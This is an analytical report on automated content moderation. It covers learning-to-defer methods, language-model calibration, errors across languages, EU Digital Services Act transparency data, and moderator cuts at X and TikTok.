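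| Invented post | Score | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the moderator is wrong | Reduction from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slang in a dialect the moderator doesn't know | 0.55 | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| Joke that may be sexist | 0.42 | 42% | 38% | 4 points |
| News report that quotes a slur | 0.70 | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Coded phrase that local moderators recognise | 0.20 | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
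| Plain threat | 0.96 | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

Without review, the platform makes 1.41 errors on average. Suppose moderators have time to review two posts. If they review the two the model is least certain about, the slang and the joke, the average rises slightly to 1.42. If they review the two with the highest scores, the threat and the news report, it falls to 1.14. If they review the two selected by learning to defer, the news report and the coded phrase, it falls to 1.00.

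To train such a model, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its possible answers. For each training example, they need the correct answer and the human's answer. If the human was wrong, the training rewards only the correct answer. If the human was right, it also rewards deferring. The model can then concentrate on the cases that people get wrong, which helps when it is too simple, or has too little data, to learn everything. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which described an earlier version of the method, found that learning to defer was more accurate than handing over the cases the model was unsure of, at every rate of deferral it tested.

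Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 24,783 tweets with a simulated moderator who made more mistakes on tweets in African American English. The classifier alone was about 89.5% accurate, and the combined system was 92.9% accurate. A simpler method, which separately estimates the model's and the human's chances of being correct and compares them, reached 92.4%. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs, so most of the gain over the classifier alone came from adding the moderator.

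Adding a fair moderator can also widen the gap in wrong removals between groups. The classifier's false positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. The gap was only 3 points for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweets, but it grew to 45 points when the simpler method combined the moderator with the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure.

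A platform that wants to use learning to defer needs correct answers from a source other than the moderators it is modelling. If it treats each moderator's verdict as the truth, moderators appear never to err. Their advantage over the model on each post then equals the model's chance of being wrong, and the rule goes back to sending them the posts the model is least certain about.

### Language models: confidence and the gain from routing

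Both approaches need a good estimate of when the model is wrong. With a language model, this can be the probability it assigns to its answer or the confidence it outputs in words or numbers. In the benchmark that found all six general-purpose models overconfident, Hu also prompted each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. For every model, the ratings matched accuracy better than the probabilities did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points with the ratings and 20 with the probabilities. But the probabilities were better for ranking the model's answers by how likely they were to be wrong, and so for choosing posts for review.

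The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can hide a much larger gap on one kind of post. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was within about 3 points of its accuracy on harmful items but 73 points too high on benign ones. It flagged 85% of the benign items, including a person's description of coming out to their parents. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was more likely to miss harmful items (19%) than to wrongly flag benign ones (10%).

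*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across a range of tasks outside moderation, models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If this also holds for moderation, a model's stated confidence is least reliable in the review band, where the hard posts are.

Bachar and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong, using the language model's probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had labelled the case inconclusive. The table compares this predictor with a threshold on the language model's probabilities. Both were applied to GPT-4o-mini's decisions on about 900 English examples, of which it got 150 wrong. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published scores, on the assumption that reviewers are always right.

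| How the system chose cases for review | Reviews | Errors caught | Review efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own probabilities | 331 | 117 | 35% |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 71% |

The predictor found nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. It is less clear whether those reviews are worth their cost. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the ratio Bachar and colleagues use, the predictor's 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and prevent 105, while the 331 reviews cost as much as 212 errors and prevent 117.

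On a harder set of short videos in 12 languages, the predictor's review efficiency ranged from about 28% to 53% across the nine language models tested. At the same cost ratio, the reviews would cost more than the errors they prevented for all nine models. Bachar and colleagues still report savings for most of the models because of the double counting in their formula. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the reviews would be worthwhile for every model. That ratio is more plausible when the error involves a death threat than when it loses an advertising customer.

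Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without improving their calibration. Training a model to reason may work better. In Hu's benchmark, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way had an average calibration error of 11 points, compared with 37 for the original.

### Errors by language and dialect

Most of these tests used English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) covered eight languages, using tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, sampled by language and country, using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

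No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold in any language tested. GPT-5.1, which received no training examples for the task, achieved high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers performed especially poorly in non-European languages, but they also did worse in English than in several other European languages. Many of the tweets wrongly flagged as hate speech were rude but did not attack a protected group, or quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

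The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, only roughly one in 22 of these top-scoring tweets was hateful, so removing them all automatically would be wrong about 95% of the time. Moderators could instead find half of the hateful tweets by reading only that 3.2%.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated human review of tweets ranked by classifier score and early engagement. They assumed that three moderators would check each tweet and that each could judge 100 tweets an hour. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. English, French and German users would have got meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would have got almost none. About 1,000 moderators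 could prevent much of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result because it had more tweets and worse classifiers.

Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech in English would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. Their results support this only for a system that keeps human review, since none of the software they tested could do the job alone. The cost estimate also depends on moderators acting soon after a tweet appears.

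Many languages have even less coverage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hate speech datasets in 15 African languages. Model performance on these datasets depended heavily on the language. AfriHate's creators also noted that platforms in parts of the Global South had failed to moderate and had also removed posts because of keywords taken out of context. Most safety tests include no text that mixes languages, though many people write that way.

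*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harmful-content detectors flag African American English disproportionately, even when a post never mentions race. The size of this problem is less clear for current language models used as moderators. Hu's benchmark, for example, does not break down results by dialect.

### When moderators disagree

All of these error rates compare a model with human labels, and people often disagree about which label is right. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators had an overall kappa of 0.50 when they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, with a range from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

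Raw agreement can look much better than kappa, which corrects for chance. The same annotators agreed more than 97% of the time about whether a tweet was a scam, but the average kappa across languages was only 0.25. Two people who each label 2% of tweets as scams at random will agree on about 96% of tweets. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators who checked whether examples matched moderation guidelines agreed about 90% of the time. If every example had a right answer and two annotators erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect model scored against one annotator's labels would then appear to be wrong on about 5% of examples.

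Annotators disagree more about the posts that matter most for review. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) measured an average disagreement score of 0.50 for posts that the majority called hateful and 0.13 for the rest. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) cites a study in which its authors, amateurs and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time, mostly because the authors saw hate speech where the others did not.

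Annotators disagree partly because of who they are. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested 170 annotators and linked their decisions to differences such as age and personality. Hiring more people from the targeted group may not resolve these disagreements, since members of the same community can disagree about a reclaimed slur, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out.

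The usual remedy is a majority vote. If three moderators are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 45% of the time, the majority is still wrong 43% of the time, even with three times as many reviews. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but does little for posts that divide people. Tonneau and colleagues added a discussion when there was no majority, and the lead author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. This makes the labels more consistent but more dependent on one person's reading of the policy.

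Another approach keeps the disagreement in the training data. *A Holistic Approach* describes an experiment by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in which a model trained on separate annotators' labels did as well as or better than similar models trained on combined labels. Its uncertainty also matched disagreement between people. A score near 0.5 from such a model may mean that moderators would disagree, in which case asking one more moderator would do little to settle the decision.

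Bachar and colleagues try to separate missing evidence from unclear rules by letting the language model give either of two inconclusive answers. If the model lacks evidence, such as a transcript, the post goes to a senior reviewer. If the rule doesn't clearly cover the post, the answer prompts the platform to update the rule.

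## 2023 to 2026: European rules make platforms report automation and error rates

Researchers can count a model's mistakes on a public dataset, but only the platforms have the data to count the mistakes in their own moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires them to publish those counts. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter).

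### A reason for every decision

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to issue a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account for illegal content or a breach of the platform's rules. The statement must disclose any use of automation. Under Article 24, the platform must also send each statement "without undue delay" to the European Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the database, calls this "revolutionary" compared with periodic reports and audits, because anyone can analyse individual decisions as they come in.

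The largest platforms must also report twice a year on their moderation as a whole. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, and Article 42 requires accuracy figures for each official EU language. The reports also give the number of moderators working in each language and the number and outcomes of user complaints.

The early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own categories and file formats. A common template took effect on 1 July 2025. The companies published the first reports using it in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. The template's categories match those of the database, so outsiders can check the reports against it, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

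### Automated detection and automated decision

The database has one field for whether software detected the post and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If a classifier flags a video and a moderator removes it, the detection was automated but the decision was not. If a user reports a post and software removes it without review, only the decision was automated. The second field shows how far decisions were automated, which the proactive rate did not.

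"Partially automated" is harder to interpret. For example, Meta's matching software removed copies of the Colombian police cartoon without anyone judging the individual posts, but a company could argue that the reviewer who banned the image made the decision.

The statements do not include the post, so outsiders can't judge whether a decision was right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares the database's 35 fields with ten questions that should be answerable from a record of a decision, and finds no field that would let a reader re-derive the decision. The paper does not treat the missing details as a defect, since a public database has to exclude personal data.

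### The database contradicts the companies' own reports

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' reports, most of which covered the first half of 2023. Facebook, Instagram and X had reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but had not marked their decisions in the database as fully automated.

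This contradiction persisted under the common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed all 630 million statements from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta again reported extensive automation on both. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually made them on the day the content appeared.

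Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated and as involving no automated detection, but its own report showed very high levels of full automation. These figures could differ because Pinterest's software may copy a moderator's decision about one image to every post that contains it, and the two sources may classify those copies differently.

An overall automation rate calculated from the database depends mostly on how Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest fill in one field. TikTok's fully automated decisions make up about 24% of the 630 million statements. Counting every decision by the other three platforms as fully automated would add another 64 percentage points.

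The number of decisions also differs between the two sources. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. These actions account for most moderation.

| July to December 2025 | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
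| YouTube, user content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, advertising | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

YouTube's statements are almost all about advertising, so they contain very little information about how it moderates videos. X submits statements only about illegal content, and it labelled almost all of its 220,000 as concerning synthetic media. X's transparency report was much more complete than its statements, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams may handle the two. They could not establish which source was right for any platform, and comparing the sources would not reveal decisions missing from both.

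### Five platforms compared

The next table covers the same half-year. Most of its figures come from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the new reports. The automation column comes from Trujillo and colleagues.

| | Fully automated decisions | Illegal-content notices handled by software | EU languages that moderators cover, out of 24 | Complaints per month | Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal |
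|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | none in the database, extensive in its report | 0% | 23 | 1,082,000 | 30% |
| Instagram | none in the database, extensive in its report | 0% | 23 | 1,413,000 | 40% |
| TikTok | 91% in the database | not reported | 22 | 2,513,000 | 46% |
| YouTube | far more in its report than in the database | 57% | 23 | 67,000 | 27% |
| X | almost none in the database | 1% | 9 | 105,000 | 6% |

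TikTok's own figure for that half-year is close to the one in the database. According to Global Dating Insights, the company acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million for the first half of 2025, but that total did not yet include comments, so the increase is a poor measure of how much stricter the platform had become.

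About 61% of the notices YouTube receives concern copyright, which matching software can often check. This helps explain YouTube's high share of automated notices.

### The error rates describe different sets of posts

The template includes three measures of automated moderation: precision, recall and accuracy. Precision and recall have their usual meanings, and accuracy is the share of all judged posts that the system got right, including innocent posts it left alone. The results look excellent at first, except for some of the recall figures.

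| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the judged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertising | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

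The last column is not in the reports, but it follows from the other three if they all describe the same posts. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of the posts that are violations. The system misses v(1 − R) of all the posts and wrongly flags vR(1 − P)/P of them. Together these are the errors, 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For TikTok, v is about 0.96. Out of 1,000 posts, 964 would be violations, of which the system would catch 904 and miss 60. It would also wrongly flag 22 of the other 36 posts. Hardly any real stream of uploads contains such a high share of violations, so TikTok probably measured its system on posts that it already suspected. If so, its recall of 94% leaves out violations that it never suspected.

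Assuming Facebook rounded an accuracy of at least 99.5% up to 100%, its figures imply that fewer than one in 100 of the posts it judged were violations. That is much closer to the rate of violations among all the posts people make. Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore look worse than TikTok's mainly because Facebook's test was harder. With so few violations, Facebook's accuracy of 100% is also uninformative.

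YouTube's recall figure for user content probably understates how many violations its software detects. The figures imply that software caught only 16 of about 10,800 violations in a million posts, yet automated systems first flag nearly all the videos that YouTube removes. YouTube may have counted a violation as caught only if software also made the final decision.

The assumption behind the last column does not hold for every platform. Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. With that precision and recall, accuracy can't be below 89%, so the three figures can't all come from the same set of posts.

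The companies also define errors differently. TikTok counts an automated decision as correct if a later check confirms it. By this measure, 97.6% were correct, which matches the precision in its report. A few months earlier, it had published an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the precision of all its removals worldwide as more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, lower than the EU figures for automated systems. X and YouTube used the template's three measures, and YouTube calculated them separately for advertising.

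The platforms would be hard to rank even if they used identical definitions, because they moderate different things. About 90% of X's own-initiative decisions are about illegal products, scams and fake accounts, while 55% of YouTube's are about violence, hate and other disturbing content. X mostly suspends accounts, YouTube mostly removes posts, and TikTok limits the visibility of posts in more than half of its decisions. A precision of 99.8% on fake accounts is little evidence of how well X would judge a reclaimed slur.

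The breakdown by language would be especially useful because Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed much worse in some languages than in others. Of these five platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language.

### Complaints as a check on the error rates

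Successful complaints provide a rough test of the published error rates. Instagram received about 8.5 million complaints in the half-year and reversed 3.4 million (40%) of the decisions. Those reversals equal about 6% of the 55.9 million actions it took on its own initiative, twice the 3% error rate implied by its precision. TikTok's 6.9 million reversals equal 2.7% of its actions, compared with an implied error rate of 2.4%.

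Most people whose posts are removed don't complain, so the share of wrong decisions should be higher than the share reversed, not lower. Some of the difference may come from complaints about human decisions or about reported posts that the platform left up. But Instagram's 3% is unlikely to be the error rate for all its decisions.

The reversal rates are also hard to compare. X's 6% is low partly because about three-quarters of its complaints never led to a decision. Among those that did, the rate was roughly 24%, close to YouTube's 27%. YouTube's figure is also a share of all complaints, whereas its 56% for the first half of 2025 was a share of decided complaints, so the lower figure doesn't show that its decisions became more accurate.

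It is also unclear how much human judgment the complaints receive, although the Act bars platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. The median time to settle a complaint was 12 minutes at Instagram and 104 hours at X. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the reports do not show whether people or algorithms reviewed the complaints.

Complaints may now be more work for TikTok's moderators than removals. TikTok received about 15 million complaints in the second half of 2025, while people took part in about 6 million of its removals in the first half of 2026. They must also have reviewed posts that stayed up. If moderators do decide the complaints, much of TikTok's human review happens after the software has acted.

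### Moderators by language

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. The 2026 figure was 64 higher than the one in the previous report, so most of the decline came before the end of 2025.

Totals for the other companies are harder to compare. A moderator who speaks three languages may count once under each, and companies don't have to report how many hours moderators work. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, and Meta counts all of them as proficient in English. It lists 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers, but they also review posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators under no particular language and did not explain what they do. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

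The moderator counts are more informative about small languages. Meta has one moderator for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian. TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 in 2023 to 11, and X has none. When a platform has no moderator who understands a post, sending it to review may do little good, however uncertain the classifier is. The platform can use machine translation, but translation can easily lose coded insults and local jokes.

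### What happens to reports of illegal content

Precision and complaints mostly reveal wrong removals. Users' reports of illegal content offer some evidence about missed violations. For every 100 items that users reported as illegal, X took 64 actions, YouTube 53, TikTok 30, Instagram 19 and Facebook 9.

A low rate of action could mean that a platform ignores valid reports or that it receives many unfounded ones. Unfounded reports are a less convincing explanation when the reports come from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise in illegal content. Trusted flaggers reported 5,255 items a month to Facebook, which took 182 actions, or 3 per 100 items. TikTok took 62 per 100. Facebook may have dealt with many items through a single action, such as suspending an account, since most of these reports concerned scams and similar abuse. The platforms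 also don't all count items and actions in the same way.

In a European project that included researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen, experts reported 1,130 examples of illegal hate speech to Facebook, X and TikTok between January 2023 and June 2024. The platforms removed 247 of them, or 22%, and Facebook had the lowest removal rate. Experts had already found and reported these examples, so the low removal rate can't be explained by classifiers failing to detect them.

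### Disputes outside the platform

Article 21 of the Act lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It checks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. It examined the content in the remaining 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

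| Type of dispute | Cases in which the centre reviewed the content | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a reported post | about 2,150 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Including the default decisions would raise the overall overturn rate to 88%, but nobody had checked whether the platforms were wrong in those cases. The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions on removed posts, about two-thirds of them by default. The platforms were wrong in 17% of these decisions if none of the default cases were mistakes, and in 84% if all of them were.

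Even the 59% applies only to people who knew about the service and thought they had a case. The platforms the centre covers received roughly 5,000 complaints for each eligible dispute that reached it. Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of them. Two-thirds of all reviewed cases about posts left up concerned hate speech, and the centre overturned just under half of the decisions in the rest.

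The platforms also influence which cases the centre can examine. If a disputed post is still online, the centre can follow the link and judge it without the platform's help. If an account is suspended, the centre needs the platform to supply the post that led to the suspension. More than 5,000 eligible users disputed a suspension, but platforms rarely supplied the post and sometimes said they couldn't find it. If they were more willing to supply posts in cases they expected to win, the 35% overturn rate would be too low.

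The results are more useful for showing which kind of error is common within a category. The centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under the rules on restricted goods, but none of 19 decisions to leave such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave posts up. Neither sample is random, but they suggest that platforms remove too many posts under the restricted goods rules and fail to remove a good deal of hate speech.

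Platforms often do not carry out decisions that go against them. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out its decisions on posts reported by the three organisations. In the rest, the platforms had refused or not replied.

### What the Commission has demanded

In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. The Commission found that Meta had not given users adequate ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It also objected to misleading design that made reporting harder on Facebook and Instagram. Such obstacles lower the published numbers of complaints and reversals.

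The Commission also preliminarily found that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. None of these preliminary findings concerned the accuracy of automated moderation.

The Commission's main demand on automation has been that platforms use the common template for their reports. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define full and partial automation more precisely and have software check the reports for errors before publication. Such checks could catch a missing language or three measures that contradict each other, but not whether a platform chose test posts that made its automated systems look more accurate.

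The Commission is discussing standards for account suspensions with platforms, national regulators and dispute bodies, which could reduce the number of default decisions. Better access to public data would let researchers look for violations that platforms had left up, but it would not help them find wrong removals, since removed posts are no longer public.

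## 2022 to 2026: X and TikTok cut moderation staff

The European reports began too late to record X's largest cuts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and Social Media Today says it cut around 80% of its total staff that year. The most detailed figures on its safety teams come from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In June 2023, eSafety sent X a legal notice asking how the company enforced its rules on hate, and published the answers in January 2024.

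### Fewer staff and slower responses at X

The table gives the changes since the sale, from eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| | Change after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | −30% |
| Trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region | −45% |
| Moderators whom X employed directly | −52% |
| Public policy staff | −78% |
| Trust and safety engineers | −80% |
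| Median time to respond to a report about a tweet | +20% |
| Median time to respond to a report about a direct message | +75% |

The 52% excludes moderators who worked for contractors, so the total number of moderators may have fallen by less. The loss of engineers also matters, because a platform that is short of moderators can rely more on its classifiers but needs engineers to keep them accurate as language changes. X also told eSafety that it had no tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person.

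The delays were worst for hateful direct messages, where users had the least protection. X relied entirely on user reports to find these messages, so nothing else would catch one while its report waited.

Facebook's simulations showed that a small loss of staff can multiply waiting times on a busy queue. By comparison, a 20% delay is modest for a company that had lost half of its own moderators. Contractors may have taken over the work, the moderators may have had time to spare before the cuts, or X may have closed more reports with little or no review. Response times can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure whether decisions were correct.

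eSafety says only that the staff cuts "coincided with" the slower responses. X had also let banned users return. It reinstated 6,103 accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, apparently counting only Australian ones, and gave them no extra scrutiny. It had previously suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called the combination "a bit of a perfect storm". More reports and fewer people to read them would both lengthen the wait, and the figures don't separate the two.

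According to Social Media Today, X's EU reports showed 2,294 moderation staff in November 2023 and 1,059 in the report on the second half of 2025, a fall of 54%. The decline began quickly. The European Commission, quoted by EUbusiness, said X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since its October 2023 report and reduced the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to 7.

It isn't clear how many of these people work on European posts. X probably also had less to moderate, since its EU users fell by 15% in the second half of 2025 alone, to 64.8 million. Australia's later report on terrorist material gives no update on X's staff. eSafety sent X a notice for that report in March 2024, but its *Responses to transparency notices* lists answers only from Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit and Telegram.

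### TikTok's cuts by place and date

TikTok's cuts started later and came in smaller rounds. In 2024 it cut moderators in the Netherlands, then told about 500 people in Malaysia, most of them moderators, that they would lose their jobs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reported that at least 125 of about 500 British safety workers were also at risk. That number comes from a Communication Workers Union (CWU) survey in which 125 of 127 respondents had received a warning. The true number was probably higher, although people at risk had more reason to reply.

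| Date | Place | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Malaysia | about 500 |
| October 2024 | United Kingdom | at least 125 at risk |
| February 2025 | Singapore | at least a dozen |
| Summer 2025 | Berlin | 150 |
| August 2025 | London | several hundred at risk |
| July 2026 | Singapore | about 20 |
| July 2026 | Dublin | about 300 |
| October 2026 | Nashville | 250 |

The earlier Singapore figure comes from The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), which also reports further cuts in Malaysia in July 2026. The later figure comes from an employee who spoke to the Singapore news site AsiaOne for *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026).

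TikTok is creating 320 new posts in Dublin, but about 300 workers will leave overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). If the 300 is a net figure, TikTok is ending about 620 existing jobs there. TikTok's US business is also closing its Nashville office and laying off the 250 employees there. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reports that the closure affects moderation staff but does not say how many of the 250 were moderators.

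### Automated or moved elsewhere?

Some of these jobs ended because software took over the decisions. In other cases, TikTok gave the same work to people in another office or at a contractor, which doesn't reduce human review.

TikTok has cited both automation and moving work elsewhere to explain its cuts. In an October 2024 email, it told British staff that the changes would let it "further leverage advanced technology", but also promised more collaboration with "third-party partners". One moderator told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some roles had already moved to countries with much lower pay. In August 2025, TikTok planned to move work from London to other European offices and outside providers, and said that automation already made over 85% of its removals.

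The 2026 cuts are also hard to classify. TikTok told The Straits Times that it was "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs" and did not attribute the July layoffs to AI. However, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* presented the loss of hundreds of moderators as part of a switch to AI moderation. TikTok gave efficiency as its reason for the Nashville closure, while Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) linked it to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes platforms adopting AI while also relocating part of the work.

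TikTok's global figures help to distinguish automation from relocation. Moving work from a moderator in London to one in Colombia does not change the automated share of removals, because a person still makes the decision. That share rose from 81% in spring 2024 to 97% in spring 2026, so software must have taken over a good deal of the work, although nobody outside the company can say which jobs it replaced.

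Moving the work also saves money. Some moderators in Colombia at Teleperformance, a TikTok contractor, earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, when British moderators earned about £2,000. Cheaper review normally widens the review band, but moderators who know the language or local politics less well may make more mistakes, which can narrow it. In the earlier example with F = 10 and M = 20, the band runs from 0.11 to 0.73 when moderators cost 1 per review and are wrong 10% of the time. If their replacements cost 0.12 but are wrong 20% of the time, the band narrows to between 0.12 and 0.66. No public evidence shows whether TikTok's contractors make more mistakes than the people they replaced.

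### Why the automation share says little about accuracy

TikTok often cites its automation share when it cuts staff. The figure was 80% in October 2024 and over 85% in August 2025. It was 97.4% for the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The share shows how TikTok removed videos. It doesn't show whether the removals were correct, and it leaves out violations that stayed up. In the first row of the next table, there are 100 violations and the platform removes them all. In each of the other rows, the share rises to 95% for a different reason.

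| Invented case | Removed by software | Removed by moderators | Automation share | Wrong removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 violations | 20 violations | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| The classifier improves | 95 violations | 5 violations | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Most moderators leave | 80 violations | 4 violations | 95% | 0 | 16 |
| Most moderators leave and the threshold falls badly | 80 violations, 15 innocent videos | 5 violations | 95% | 15 | 15 |

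In the last row, the platform removes as many videos as it did at the start, so the problem isn't visible in the total number of removals either.

TikTok's software did remove more videos, so the company's real totals rule out the simplest version of the third row. The table below shows the global figures over the period of the cuts. The 2024 figures come from ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2024 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024), The Citizen's *TikTok removes nearly one million videos in SA for violations* and Nairametrics (2025). The 2025 figures come from The Express Tribune's *TikTok removed nearly 25m Pakistani videos in early 2025*, The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and IT-Online. The 2026 figures come from Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes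 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* and from allAfrica.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Automation share | Other removals | Reinstated | Reinstated as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 178.8 million | 81% | 34.4 million | 5.4 million | 3.0% |
| July to September 2024 | 147 million | 80% | 29 million | – | – |
| October to December 2024 | 153 million | – | – | – | – |
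| January to March 2025 | 211 million | 87% | 27 million | 7.5 million | 3.6% |
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million | 7.4 million | 3.9% |
| July to September 2025 | 204.5 million | 91% | 17.9 million | 9.0 million | 4.4% |
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87% | 22.7 million | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 184.0 million | 97% | 6.0 million | 8.8 million | 4.8% |
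| April to June 2026 | 188.3 million | 97% | 4.9 million | 6.3 million | 3.3% |

From spring 2024 to spring 2026, quarterly automated removals rose by 39 million, or 27%, while other removals fell by 86%. The fall in other removals raised the automation share much more than the growth in automated ones did. The share would have risen to 97% even if software had removed no more videos than in spring 2024, but to only 84% if moderators had kept removing as many as before.

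Other removals fell most between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. This drop followed the London cuts, but the timing doesn't prove that the cuts caused it. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business has also begun to publish its own data. If TikTok stopped counting US videos in its global totals, the quarters before and after that change are not comparable.

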